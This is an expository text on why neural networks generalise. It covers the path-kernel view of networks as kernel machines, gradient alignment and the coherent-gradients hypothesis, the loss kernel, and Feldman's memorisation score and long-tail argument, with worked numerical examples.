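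Their own solution applies to classifiers. A classifier computes a score z for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The log-softmax is the logarithm of these probabilities. The label is one-hot, which means that yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, and its derivative with respect to the log-probabilities is very simple:

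$$\ell = -\sum_k y_k \log p_k, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \log p_k} = -y_k.$$

If we count the log-softmax as the network's last layer, the outputs are log-probabilities, and the loss derivative is −1 for the correct class and 0 for the others throughout training. Each example's weight therefore stays fixed, and the kernels from all the steps add up to a single kernel. A kernel machine also needs a constant b, but the network's initial output, which serves as b, usually depends on the input. Bell and colleagues fix this by initialising the parameters of the layer before the log-softmax to zero, which makes every class equally probable for every input at the start.

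The network's error on an example still shrinks during training, and some part of the formula has to reflect this. With two classes, let z be the score of the correct class minus that of the other, and p the probability of the correct class. Then

$$\nabla_w \log p = (1-p)\, \nabla_w z.$$

As p rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the residual, 1 − p, falls from 0.5 to 0.01, so the example's contribution to the parameter update shrinks about fiftyfold if the gradient of z stays about the same size. The example's weight in the attribution stays constant, because the changing residual is included in the kernel.

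This is more than relabelling, because the new input contributes a similar factor of its own, which keeps the kernel symmetric. But Bell and colleagues acknowledge that the argument fails if we count the log-softmax as part of the loss. That choice doesn't affect the training path or the predictions, yet it determines whether the network is a kernel machine. The argument also fails for squared error, whose derivative changes with the output. Random batches complicate it further, because an example's weight drops to zero whenever the example isn't in the batch.

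Another difficulty with steps of ordinary size is that swapping the two inputs would change the result, because the exact formula averages only the test gradient along the step. Bell and colleagues restore the symmetry by tagging each input as a training or test copy and using a different feature map for each. In the first hand-worked step, x = 1 has the gradient (0.5, 1) as a training example, but as a test input its gradient moves from (0.5, 1) to (0.75, 1.125). The kernel of x = 1 with itself is therefore 1.25 for two training copies, 1.375 for one of each, and about 1.53 for two test copies. This meets the formal definition of a kernel, but it's an odd measure of similarity, and the resulting function may not be continuous. The oddity disappears as the steps shrink.

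The name matters mainly because people want to use the theory of kernel machines. A blog post, *Every Model is Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025), argues that the theorem justifies using kernel methods to analyse deep learning. Kernel ridge regression fits a kernel machine with squared error and a penalty that keeps the fitted function simple. Its standard guarantees assume the kernel was chosen without looking at the labels. The path kernel is produced by training and depends on the labels, so those guarantees don't apply to it, even if we accept the log-softmax argument. In the log-softmax version, the weights contain only the labels and the kernel contains everything else the network has learned, so an explanation of why the network generalises would have to explain the kernel.

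### The same formula for random labels

The derivation of the formula doesn't require correct labels, so the formula holds just as exactly for the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels. It therefore can't by itself explain why only the networks trained on real labels generalised. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* makes a similar argument from random labels against the idea that networks generalise because many of their parameters are redundant.

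The difference must come from the quantities inside the formula. If both networks start from the same parameters, they also start with the same tangent kernel, because it depends on the inputs and the parameters but not on the labels. At the start, only the residuals differ. Suppose that a new picture of a cat has the same kernel value k with 100 training pictures of cats, and that the residuals are +1 for pictures labelled "cat" and −1 for the others. With correct labels, the contributions of the 100 pictures all have the same sign and add up to 100k. If a coin toss decides each label, most of the contributions cancel, and the total is typically around 10k with a random sign.

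A network generalises well if its kernel treats inputs with the same true label as similar. If the kernel stayed fixed during training, the two networks would have the same kernel throughout, and the explanation would lie entirely in how well that kernel suits the real labels. In an ordinary network, the labels also affect how the kernel changes. Either way, the formula doesn't explain why this architecture and gradient descent produce a kernel that suits real photographs.

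Defenders of the formula often have a different question in mind. Morel (2026), in *An Interpolation Perspective on Neural Network Generalization*, says the formula gives "an explicit answer" to how networks generalise, by which he means how a network relates an unseen input to its training inputs. The formula does answer that question, for random labels as much as for real ones. His earlier paper with Courtois and Arias separated such questions from statistical generalisation, which is about whether the answers on new inputs tend to be right. Much of the disagreement goes away once we separate the two meanings.

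A more modest defence is that the formula shows researchers where to look for an explanation. Guo and colleagues say something close to this about mode collapse, a failure in which an image generator produces only a few kinds of picture. The formula shows how a preference for certain pictures can spread through the kernel from some of the generator's random inputs to many others. But they say explaining how the preference arises requires further analysis.

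They also derive a testable condition from the formula. If a prediction is a weighted sum of tangent-kernel values, a network can classify correctly only if a flat boundary separates the gradients of the two classes. They trained a network to tell points on a circle from points inside it, then fitted a linear support vector machine (a kernel machine that finds the boundary with the widest gap between classes) to the network's gradients. The boundary closely matched the circle. It also matched a narrow ellipse in a second test, where a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel on the raw coordinates did less well.

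Separating the training points is weak evidence, though. When a network has more parameters than training examples, a flat boundary can usually separate the examples' gradients under any labels, including random ones. The boundary also had the right shape between the training points, which is more informative.

### A kernel that training changes

Domingos's third conclusion, about representations, rests on the idea that deep learning uses predefined features. On this view, which Guo and colleagues repeat, the features are the gradients of a function that the architecture fixes in advance, and gradient descent only selects among them. The architecture does determine which gradients are possible, but it also determines which functions the hidden neurons can compute. If choosing from a fixed family doesn't count as discovering a representation, no network with a fixed architecture could discover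 one.

The kernel even contains the hidden representation. Suppose the last layer computes f(x) = v · h(x), where h(x) lists the activities of the last hidden neurons and v is that layer's parameters. The gradient with respect to v is just h(x), so the tangent kernel is

$$K(x, x') = h(x) \cdot h(x') + \text{terms from the earlier layers}.$$

When training changes the hidden representation, it generally changes the kernel too, so the kernel machine view and the representation learning view are partly two descriptions of the same process.

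A better test is whether the change in the kernel improves predictions. If the features available at the start were good enough, a kernel frozen at initialisation should do about as well as one frozen later. The frozen-kernel experiments by Fort and colleagues showed that the kernel frozen at initialisation does much worse. *Properties of the After Kernel* (2021) reports a related result for support vector machines that used the tangent kernels of trained networks. For quite a while, they had much lower error on new data than the networks themselves. A network's kernel therefore seems able to contain useful structure that the network's output doesn't yet use.

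*Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (2021) also gives two mathematical examples. In the first, gradient descent outperforms the initial tangent kernel and every other kernel method. In the second, which depends on a particular choice of starting parameters, gradient descent succeeds even though no kernel method of reasonable size can guarantee doing better than a trivial prediction. These results concern kernels fixed in advance, so they don't contradict the path-kernel formula, whose kernel can only be computed by running gradient descent.

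Besides infinitely wide layers, the fixed-kernel theory requires an infinitely small learning rate and parameters that barely move from their initial values, according to *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025). Even great width may not be enough, since Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019) concluded in *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks* that a fixed kernel can't explain the performance of wide networks that are also deep. Transfer learning, in which people reuse a network trained on one task for another, is also hard for the theory to explain. *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features* argues that a fixed-kernel network can transfer learning only to the extent that the new task is the same as the old one, but practitioners routinely get more transfer than that from real networks.

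Guo and colleagues tracked how the kernel changed during training in small examples. One task was to separate points on a circle from points in a disc inside it. For several chosen points, the 100 nearest training points by ordinary distance included both classes. The 100 most similar points under the tangent kernel came increasingly from a single class as training went on. The researchers also measured kernel similarities among 100 MNIST images and among 100 CIFAR-10 images, with ten images per class in each set. The similarities showed no clear classes at the start, but after training they were high within each class and close to zero between classes.

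The researchers interpret this as a memory in an evolving feature space. Training stores information about the examples in the network's gradients, and the network predicts by retrieving what it stored about similar examples. This interpretation fits the evidence better than a fixed set of features does, because training also changes which examples count as similar. But "retrieving" is a loose description, since the training examples' contributions can differ between identical networks. It would help to repeat the image comparison with random labels. If the kernel then grouped the training images by their random labels, grouping on training images would be weak evidence about generalisation.

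Bell and colleagues, who argue for the strictest version of the kernel equivalence, take the opposite view from Domingos on representations. In their analysis, most of the contributions to a prediction reflected an overall change in the network's internal representation, which the network had fitted to a wide range of examples. Given that representation, the remaining calculation was trivial.

### Another route between the same parameter settings

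Changing one parameter at a time is an alternative route that Bell and colleagues consider equally valid. It leaves the output the same but can change the contributions.

Let pᵢ be the push that example i gives to the parameters in one step, and let ḡ be the test input's gradient averaged along the straight line. The example's contribution is pᵢ · ḡ. On another route we get a different average, ḡ′, in which we average each parameter's slope over the part of the route where that parameter moves. Both routes start and end at the same parameters, so the total change in the output is the same:

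$$\sum_i p_i \cdot (\bar g - \bar g') = 0.$$

The individual terms of this sum don't have to be zero, so a different training path can shift credit from one example to another.

As an extreme case, suppose a model outputs w₁ for training example A, w₂ for training example B, and w₁ × w₂ for a new input. Both parameters start at 0 and both labels are 1. The loss is the absolute error, whose slope is constant until the output reaches the label, so all steps have the same length. Training raises the prediction for the new input from 0 to 1.

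| Steps in training | Route within each step | Contribution of A | Contribution of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Straight line | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | w₁ first | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | w₁ first | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 100 | w₁ first | 0.495 | 0.505 |

With a single step, the choice of route entirely determines how credit is divided between A and B. If w₁ moves first, w₂ is still zero, so the change in w₁ has no effect on the product and B gets all the credit. If w₂ moves first, A gets all the credit. The prediction depends on both examples, and a single step gives no factual basis for preferring one of them.

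With more steps, the parameters' actual positions along the way determine most of the split between examples. At each step, the two routes differ by an amount proportional to the square of the step length. The number of steps is proportional to one over the step length, so the total difference shrinks as the steps get shorter. With 100 steps it is 0.005 per example. Choosing a straight line therefore makes little difference when the steps are short and we have saved the parameters at every one. If we save only a few points, the split between examples like A and B depends much more on that choice.

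## Contributions shared by many examples and contributions from one

A learned pattern differs from a memorised case in how closely the gradients of training examples align. When many examples have similar gradients, one update improves the network's output for all of them and usually for similar new inputs. Fitting an example whose gradient resembles no other barely changes the network's output for other inputs.

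### One update for many examples

Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, illustrates this with two training examples, a and b. The network can improve its output for each of them in two equally good ways, and one of these ways is the same for both. If g_ab is the common part of their gradients, and g_a and g_b are the parts that belong to one example only, the total gradient is

$$(g_a + g_{ab}) + (g_b + g_{ab}) = g_a + 2\,g_{ab} + g_b.$$

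When the gradients of two training examples have a part in common, that part counts twice in their sum, so the parameters behind it change faster. With a hundred such examples, the common part counts a hundred times, while the part specific to each example still counts once. The network learns the structure the examples share in this way, and a new input whose gradient contains the common part gains from all hundred examples.

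### Eigenvalues as learning speeds

If the tangent kernel stays fixed, we can calculate how fast a network learns shared and individual parts. Put the residuals of the n training examples in a list r and their kernel values in a square matrix K. Under gradient flow, with half the squared error as the loss,

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -K r.$$

An eigenvector of K is a list of weights v, one per training example, that K only scales, so that Kv = μv, where the factor μ is the eigenvalue. The part of the residuals that lies along v shrinks as e^(−μt), independently of the rest. The network therefore learns directions with large eigenvalues first.

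The eigenvalue also measures alignment. If v has length 1, then

$$\mu = \Big\| \sum_i v_i \nabla_w f(x_i) \Big\|^2.$$

The eigenvalue is large when the gradients, combined using these weights, add up to a long vector, and small when they nearly cancel.

To find the effect on a new input x, let k_x be the list of its kernel values with the training examples. Adding up over all the eigenvectors v_k, with eigenvalues μ_k, gives

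$$f_T(x) = f_0(x) + \sum_k \frac{1 - e^{-\mu_k T}}{\mu_k}\,(k_x \cdot v_k)\,(v_k \cdot r(0)).$$

The fraction depends on how far training has gone along a direction, and k_x · v_k depends on how strongly that direction affects x. A network can fit its training data along a direction that has no effect on x.

### Ten examples, one of them mislabelled

Suppose each of ten training examples has a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.5 with each of the others. Nine have the correct label, +1, and one has the wrong label, −1. All outputs start at zero. We want the model's prediction for a test input whose true label is +1 and whose kernel value with each of the ten examples is 0.5.

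The shared direction gives every example the same weight. Its eigenvalue is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. Every direction whose weights add up to zero has eigenvalue 0.5, so the network learns what the examples have in common eleven times as fast as what distinguishes them. The labels average 0.8, which gives the residuals

$$r_i(t) = 0.8\,e^{-5.5t} + (y_i - 0.8)\,e^{-0.5t}.$$

An example's contribution is the integral of its residual times 0.5:

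$$C_i(t) = \frac{0.4}{5.5}\left(1 - e^{-5.5t}\right) + (y_i - 0.8)\left(1 - e^{-0.5t}\right).$$

| Time | Prediction for the test input | Each correct example's contribution | Wrong example's contribution | Output for the wrong example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.485 | 0.068 | −0.123 | 0.362 |
| 1 | 0.724 | 0.151 | −0.636 | 0.088 |
| 3 | 0.727 | 0.228 | −1.326 | −0.598 |
| End | 0.727 | 0.273 | −1.727 | −1 |

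At first the network gives the mislabelled example a positive output, as it does the others. By time 1, it has almost finished learning the shared direction, and the test prediction has almost settled. For the rest of training, the network fits the wrong label. This lowers its outputs for the nine correct examples, so they keep small positive residuals, which act to raise the outputs. Between time 1 and the end, the mislabelled example's contribution changes by −1.09 and the other nine together change by +1.09. These changes cancel because the test input is equally similar to all ten examples.

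The example with the wrong label has the largest contribution, more than six times the size of any other, but its effect on the prediction is modest. With a fixed kernel and an initial prediction of zero, the final prediction is linear in the labels. Each label here has a weight of 1/11, so the wrong label adds only −0.09 to the prediction. Retraining without the example would raise the prediction by about 0.17, to 0.9.

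The same example matters much more for an input that resembles it closely. If we raise the test input's kernel value with the mislabelled example from 0.5 to 0.9 and leave the rest unchanged, the prediction is 0.22 at time 1 but −0.65 at the end, so fitting the wrong label now reverses the answer. A contribution of a given size can be part of a cancellation or decide the outcome, depending on the other contributions.

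### The coherent-gradients hypothesis

Chatterjee proposed that gradient alignment explains why networks generalise on real data even though they can fit random labels. Similar examples have similar gradients, which add up where they agree, so training moves the parameters furthest in directions that reduce the loss on many examples. These changes should carry over to new data because they depend little on any single training example.

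To test this, Chatterjee trained a network with one hidden layer on five versions of MNIST, with the labels of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images randomly shuffled. The network eventually fitted every training label in all five. It learned more slowly as the noise increased, and in the mixed datasets it learned correctly labelled images faster than wrongly labelled ones. At 25% and 50% noise, the correctly labelled images accounted for most of the early fall in the loss and the wrongly labelled ones for most of the later fall, much as in the ten-example calculation. These measurements used a sample of 400 gradients and 600 parameters. Chatterjee described the difference per image between the two groups in the first ten steps as somewhat significant but not overwhelming.

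Chatterjee also changed the training method to clip the most extreme gradient values in a batch for each parameter, so that a few examples could not move the parameter far by themselves. When at least the two highest and two lowest of 100 values were clipped, training accuracy never rose above the share of labels that were correct. This is stronger evidence than the difference in speed, because it shows that the network needed the weakly supported directions to memorise wrong labels.

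Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, developed a measure of alignment that we can write as

$$\frac{\left\| \sum_i g_i \right\|^2}{\sum_i \| g_i \|^2},$$

where gᵢ is the gradient of example i's loss. They interpret it as the number of examples, itself included, that an average example helps in one step. It equals 1 if all the gradients are at right angles and m if all m of them are identical.

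Their smallest illustration is a linear model with six parameters and four training examples. In the "real" dataset, each example has its own feature and one that all the examples share; the "random" dataset lacks the shared feature. The measure is 2.5 for the real data and 1 for the random data. After training on the real data to a perfect fit, the shared feature's weight is 0.8 and each individual weight is 0.2, so the model outputs −0.8 for a fifth example with the label −1. A model trained on the random data fits its four examples just as well but outputs 0 for the fifth.

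When every example has a kernel value of 1 with itself, the measure equals the average of the eigenvalues, each weighted by the share of the squared residual along its eigenvector. In the ten-example case, it starts at 3.7 and falls to 0.5 by time 1. It is below 1 by then because the examples' contributions partly cancel each other.

Chatterjee and Zielinski then trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet and on a version in which random noise replaced the pixels, and measured alignment on 50,000 examples. With real photographs, an average example helped about 40 examples at the peak and around 20 during most of the learning. With noise, the figure usually stayed below 5. But AlexNet, an older network, reached 40 even on noise, although its peak on real images was more than twice as high. The gradients for noise images were nearly at right angles to each other in AlexNet's first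 layer but well aligned in its last layers. An alignment figure for the whole network can therefore hide the layer where memorisation takes place.

For ImageNet, the two researchers replaced clipping with a method that needs less computation, taking the median of three small batches' gradients instead of their average. When half the images were replaced with noise, this method reduced the gap between training and test accuracy from 77.13 to 25.90 percentage points, because the network learned the real images but not the noise. It learned nothing when all the images were noise. When all the images were real, the gap fell only slightly, from 47.15 to 43.34 points. Weak directions thus explain how the network fits pure noise, but suppressing them in this way removed little of the gap on real photographs.

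Chatterjee and Zielinski also proved a bound on the gap in loss between training and test data. The bound depends on alignment through the factor √(2(1 − α)), where α is the measure divided by the number of examples. They call the bound extremely loose. With 50,000 examples, α is 0.0008 for a measure of 40 and 0.0001 for a measure of 5. The factor differs by less than a tenth of a percent between the two, so the bound can't explain the difference between real photographs and noise. The experiments support the hypothesis much better than the bound does.

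Alignment also helps explain which images a network learns early. A ResNet-50 trained only on images that such networks learn late classified 17% of the early-learned images correctly, compared with 71% for a network trained on other early-learned images. If the early images were just simpler, a network that had learned the harder ones should have done well on them too. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) quotes Chatterjee and Zielinski's description of the link between alignment and generalisation as "complicated", and proposes that part of the complication comes from a few difficult examples, which dominate the gradient once the network classifies the rest correctly.

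### Tests since 2025

Comparing every pair of gradients takes too much memory for large datasets. *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks* (Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis, 2025) instead compares each example's gradient with the network's weights, using only the last layer. This is an indirect form of the same comparison, since the weights are largely a sum of earlier gradients. The score rises when most examples' gradients align with the weights and falls when a few unusual examples dominate. Using the score to decide when to stop training worked as well as or better than most validation-based methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and added only about 2.5 seconds per pass through ImageNet. This supports alignment as a practical signal of generalisation, but doesn't show that alignment between examples causes it.

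Language data show a similar contrast. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) compared gradients from clean and corrupted text in a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and found that the clean gradients were clearly better aligned. Their advantage grew with the batch size, as it should if clean gradients add up and corrupted ones partly cancel. The model had random initial parameters, so the comparison concerns the start of training, and it covered only the layer that represents words. *Memorization in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) found less memorisation in networks that classify the nodes of a graph when the final tangent kernel was closer to the ideal kernel for the labels.

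The eigenvalue account also predicts how the size of the dataset affects training time. Most training uses the average loss, which divides all the eigenvalues by the number of examples. For ten examples like those above, the shared eigenvalue becomes 0.55 and the others 0.05. For a hundred, they become 0.505 and 0.005. With ten times as much data, learning the shared direction takes almost the same time, but fitting individual examples takes ten times as long. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports this pattern in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The models generalised first and memorised later, and the time at which memorisation began grew roughly in proportion to the number of training images.

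Good test results don't require much shared structure, though. *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* (Amarel, Hengartner et al., 2025) studied networks that predict the next moment of a simulated fluid flow. The influence of one example on another faded quickly as the time between them grew, and almost vanished between flows that began from different kinds of initial state. A network that had learned the physical law should use what it learns at one time at all other times, because the same law applies at every moment. The networks still had low test error, probably because the test inputs had close neighbours in the training data.

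This result depends partly on how Amarel and colleagues measure influence. They rescale the gradients, which gives less weight to the directions in which the network's outputs are most sensitive. Many examples may share those directions, so the plain tangent kernel might show more overlap. Amarel and colleagues also found that a few eigenvectors with very large eigenvalues dominated the kernel, which would be consistent with all the flows sharing some structure.

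A more basic challenge is that networks may not need gradient descent to generalise. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied a procedure that draws random parameters until a network fits the training data. Such a network has no training gradients to align. They proved that networks found this way generalise worse as they become wider but better as they become deeper. Alignment can therefore explain how gradient descent finds a solution that generalises without explaining why such solutions are common among all those that fit.

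### Distance and class boundaries

Bell and colleagues looked at how individual training points contributed in their three-cluster problem. They used the centre of each cluster as a test input and plotted its exact path-kernel value with every training point. The values did not follow ordinary distance. They suggest that the network had learned its own set of directions for transforming the data before classifying it.

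Distance may have been a poor guide in this problem. The clusters differ only in their first two coordinates, where their centres are about 4 apart. If the points have a standard deviation of 1 in all 100 dimensions, a typical point is about 10 from the centre of its own cluster and about 10.8 from the centre of another. A network that classifies such points well has to ignore most of what determines the distance between them. The experiment shows that the network did so, but it is weaker evidence about data in which distance is informative.

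Some points, mostly close to the boundaries between classes, had slightly higher values than the rest of their class. Bell and colleagues attribute this to the last part of training, when the network classifies most points confidently, their residuals are close to zero, and only points on the wrong side of a boundary still add much to the gradient. In this version of the kernel the residual is part of the kernel value, so a point that stays hard to fit keeps adding to its total. The wrong example in the ten-example calculation gained most of its contribution in the same way. A high value for a boundary point may therefore mean that the network took a long time to fit it, not that the point is the most informative about its class.

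### Shared structure in the final network

Contributions require the training path. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, look for shared structure using only the final parameters w* and the training data. They change the parameters slightly at random, many times, and record how the loss on each input responds. If the losses on two inputs tend to rise and fall together, the network probably handles both inputs with the same parameters. The loss kernel is the covariance of the two losses:

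$$K_{\mathrm{loss}}(z, z') = \mathrm{Cov}_w\left[\ell(z; w),\, \ell(z'; w)\right], \qquad p(w) \propto e^{-\beta L(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|w - w^*\|^2}.$$

The probability p(w) is higher for changes that keep the training loss L low and stay near w*. The setting β controls how strongly p(w) depends on the loss, and γ controls how strongly it depends on the distance from w*.

If the changes are small and equally likely in all directions, the covariance is proportional to the dot product of the two loss gradients. For a network with one output, this dot product is the tangent kernel at the end of training multiplied by the two residuals. Requiring a low training loss alters this relationship by restricting changes in directions that would worsen the fit.

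Adam and colleagues first tried the method on a small transformer trained to do addition and division modulo 97, with separate symbols for the two tasks. Covariances between addition and division problems were close to zero, while those within a task were much larger. We would expect this if the network used separate parameters for each task, but the researchers did not establish that it did.

They then applied it to Inception-v1, an image classifier, using 10,000 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they found the 30 with different labels whose losses correlated most strongly with its own. These neighbours belonged to related categories in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, more often than expected by chance. The photographs divided most broadly into animals and things, which contained smaller groups such as dogs, birds and musical instruments. This structure was almost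 absent before training, but animals and things began to separate by step 710, dogs formed a group by step 1,388, and finer groups followed. This order resembles the one in the eigenvalue account, where the most widely shared directions come first.

Leaving out photographs with the same label was important because random changes to the last layer can raise or lower the loss for a whole label at once. Adam and colleagues could recover the labels perfectly from an untrained network after ten sampling steps, so a group of photographs with the same label is not evidence that the network has learned anything about them. The neighbours also depended on γ, tending to match in colour when it was small and in meaning when it was large. The WordNet structure is real, but it is one of several patterns the method can bring out.

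In another test, the researchers gave 1,000 training images wrong labels and trained the network until it converged. The loss variance averaged 2.138 for the mislabelled images and 1.112 for the others. A randomly chosen mislabelled image had a higher variance than a randomly chosen normal one about 96% of the time. This fits the idea that memorising an image requires precise parameter values, which small changes easily disturb. More surprisingly, the mislabelled images formed a separate group in a map of the correlations. If each depended on directions that no other example used, their losses should vary independently. Perhaps the network memorised many of them using some of the same parameters.

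The loss kernel can't divide a prediction among training examples. But unlike the contributions, it depends only on the final parameters, the training data and the settings. If the same structure appears in the loss kernel and in the contributions, it isn't due only to the path that training took.

### When the kernel changes

The eigenvalue calculation relies on a fixed kernel. In ordinary networks the kernel changes during training, so its eigenvectors rotate and their eigenvalues grow or shrink. A direction that the network learns slowly at first can be learned quickly later, and two inputs can come to share structure. Chatterjee pointed out that the similarity between examples in a network starts out mostly independent of the task and becomes specific to it during training.

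The alignment measurements suggest this. If the kernel is fixed, the loss is squared error and all self-similarities are equal, the weighted average eigenvalue can only fall, because the residuals shrink fastest along the directions with the largest eigenvalues. In ResNet-50, the measure rose from about 1 to 40 before it fell. The usual loss for classifiers is not squared error, which complicates the comparison, but a changing kernel is the natural explanation for the rise.

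Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, extend the account to changing kernels. In one of their networks, the change in the kernel peaked at 4.8 times the size of the initial kernel and settled at 2.4 times. They use directions defined by the whole training path rather than the eigenvectors at one moment. Training reduces the loss along some of these directions, which they call the signal channel, and does not reduce it at all along the rest, which they call the reservoir. They proved that error left in the reservoir cannot affect any test prediction. In the fixed-kernel case, this is because an eigenvalue of zero means that the combined gradient is zero, so its dot product with any new input's gradient is zero too.

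The theorem covers only noise that the network never fits, so it does not apply to the wrong label in the ten-example case. The network fits that label completely, even though the test prediction hardly changes after time 1. *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization* (2026) gives two reasons why a direction can have little effect on test inputs. Training may barely move along it, or movement along it may transfer poorly to those inputs. The wrong label is a case of poor transfer, although transfer to the test input that closely resembled the mislabelled example was strong enough to reverse the prediction.

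Litman and Guo also argue that random batches help limit memorisation inside the signal channel. Shared structure pushes the parameters in the same direction at every step, so its effect grows in proportion to training time. Random differences between batches partly cancel, so their effect grows only with the square root of training time. But a wrong label that stays in the dataset doesn't cancel this way, because it pushes the parameters in the same direction on every pass. Their bound has a separate term for this noise, which also grows in proportion to training time but shrinks with the square root of the number of examples.

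For squared error, they proved that the change in the test outputs is a linear function of the change in the training outputs, even when the kernel changes a great deal. In their experiment, the calculated changes had a correlation of 0.991 with the real ones and a relative error of 0.165. The linear function depends on kernel values between the test and training inputs throughout the run, so it describes how training affected the outputs for those test inputs, and we can't compute it from the training examples alone.

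## Measuring whether a network memorised an example

We knew in advance which label was wrong in the ten-example calculation, but in a real dataset we need a way to tell which examples a network memorised.

### The memorisation score

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined the memorisation score of training example i as

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i) = y_i] \; - \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i) = y_i].$$

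S is the training set, S^∖i is the same set without example i, and h is a network that the training procedure A produces. The probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the starting parameters. If 98% of the networks trained with a photograph predict its label, and only 10% of those trained without it do, the photograph's score is 0.88. A typical photograph scores close to 0 because networks predict its label whether or not they trained on it.

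The expected memorisation score, averaged over the training set, equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy, because an example left out of training is effectively a test example. For the CIFAR10 networks of Zhang and colleagues, this implies an average score of about 0.9 with random labels and about 0.14 with real ones.

The same comparison can measure the influence of training example i on test example j:

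$$\mathrm{infl}(i, j) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x'_j) = y'_j] \; - \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x'_j) = y'_j].$$

The memorisation score is therefore an example's influence on itself.

### The long-tail argument

Feldman argued that good generalisation can require memorisation, though people often treat the two as opposites. Suppose one of the thousand mangoes a shopper has tried was green but good. It may have belonged to a variety that stays green when ripe, or it may have been a fluke, and the other 999 mangoes don't help to decide which. If the variety exists, the shopper can only get the next mango of that variety right by remembering this one. Remembering it does little harm if it was a fluke.

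Feldman's model divides the data into many kinds of case, such as bird species photographed from particular angles. A few kinds are common, and a long tail of others is rare. The learner doesn't know the frequencies in advance and often can't predict the label of a kind it has never seen. Let α be the frequency of a kind and n the number of training examples. Any learner's expected error then exceeds the lowest achievable error by at least τ₁ for each example that it fails to fit and that is the only one of its kind, where

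$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2 (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}.$$

The chance that a kind appears exactly once in training is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ₁ is the average frequency of the kinds that appeared once, which is how often we should expect to see such a kind again.

Feldman worked out a case with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, where the frequency of the i-th most common kind is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training examples are the only ones of their kind, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. With ten equally common classes, a learner that guesses on these examples gets 90% of them wrong. This adds about 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or 7 percentage points, to an error that could have been about 15%.

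The argument even applies to some wrong labels. A mislabelled image's label may still be the learner's best guess if the image is the only one of its kind. But when the training set has many correctly labelled images of the same kind, the learner can infer the right label from them, and fitting the wrong one can only do harm.

All this assumes that fitting one example improves predictions for others of its kind. Feldman showed that this holds for some linear classifiers and thought it likely for deep networks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear how far such theoretical results apply to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare cases can also improve predictions for new combinations of them.

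### Testing the argument on images

If Feldman is right, many memorised training images should each help the network classify a few particular test images. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Zhang looked for such pairs of training and test images in MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

Retraining separately for every image would have taken millions of runs. Each network was instead trained on a random 70% of the data, so that the same networks could be used to score every image. An image's score is the share of networks trained on it that classify it correctly, minus the same share among networks not trained on it. With 4,000 networks, about 2,800 include a given image and 1,200 don't, and the error bound then puts the standard deviation of a score at no more than about 0.035. The scores are probably somewhat too high for the full dataset, because each image has fewer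 similar images in a 70% sample.

On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images had memorisation scores above 0.25. Images with scores near 0 looked typical, while those near 1 were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled. Removing high-scoring images lowered test accuracy more than removing the same number at random. Networks memorised far less of MNIST because its digits vary little and each class has many examples.

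Feldman and Zhang then selected pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

| Dataset | Networks trained | Pairs found | Test images in the pairs | Test images influenced by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4,000 | 35 | 33 (0.33% of the test set) | 31 |
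| CIFAR-100 | 4,000 | 1,015 | 888 (8.88%) | 774 |
| ImageNet | 2,000 | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.92%) | 1,298 |

The CIFAR-100 pairs involve 964 training images, less than 2% of the training set. Removing them lowered test accuracy by 2.46 percentage points, about as much as removing 11,000 random images. Almost all of the drop came from the 888 test images in the pairs, on which accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%.

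Part of this benefit comes from flaws in the datasets. Influences above 0.4 almost always involved near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, and memorisation raises accuracy more on a benchmark that has such photographs in both its training and test sets than it would on truly new data. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs looked alike without coming from the same series, which is good evidence for the long-tail argument.

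Typical images can matter for accuracy even when their self-influence is low. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) ranked ImageNet images by an estimate of self-influence that uses gradients and curvature instead of retraining. Removing the images with the lowest self-influence hurt accuracy more than removing those with the highest. A typical image can have a score of zero because similar images remain when it is removed, but accuracy still depends on having enough of them.

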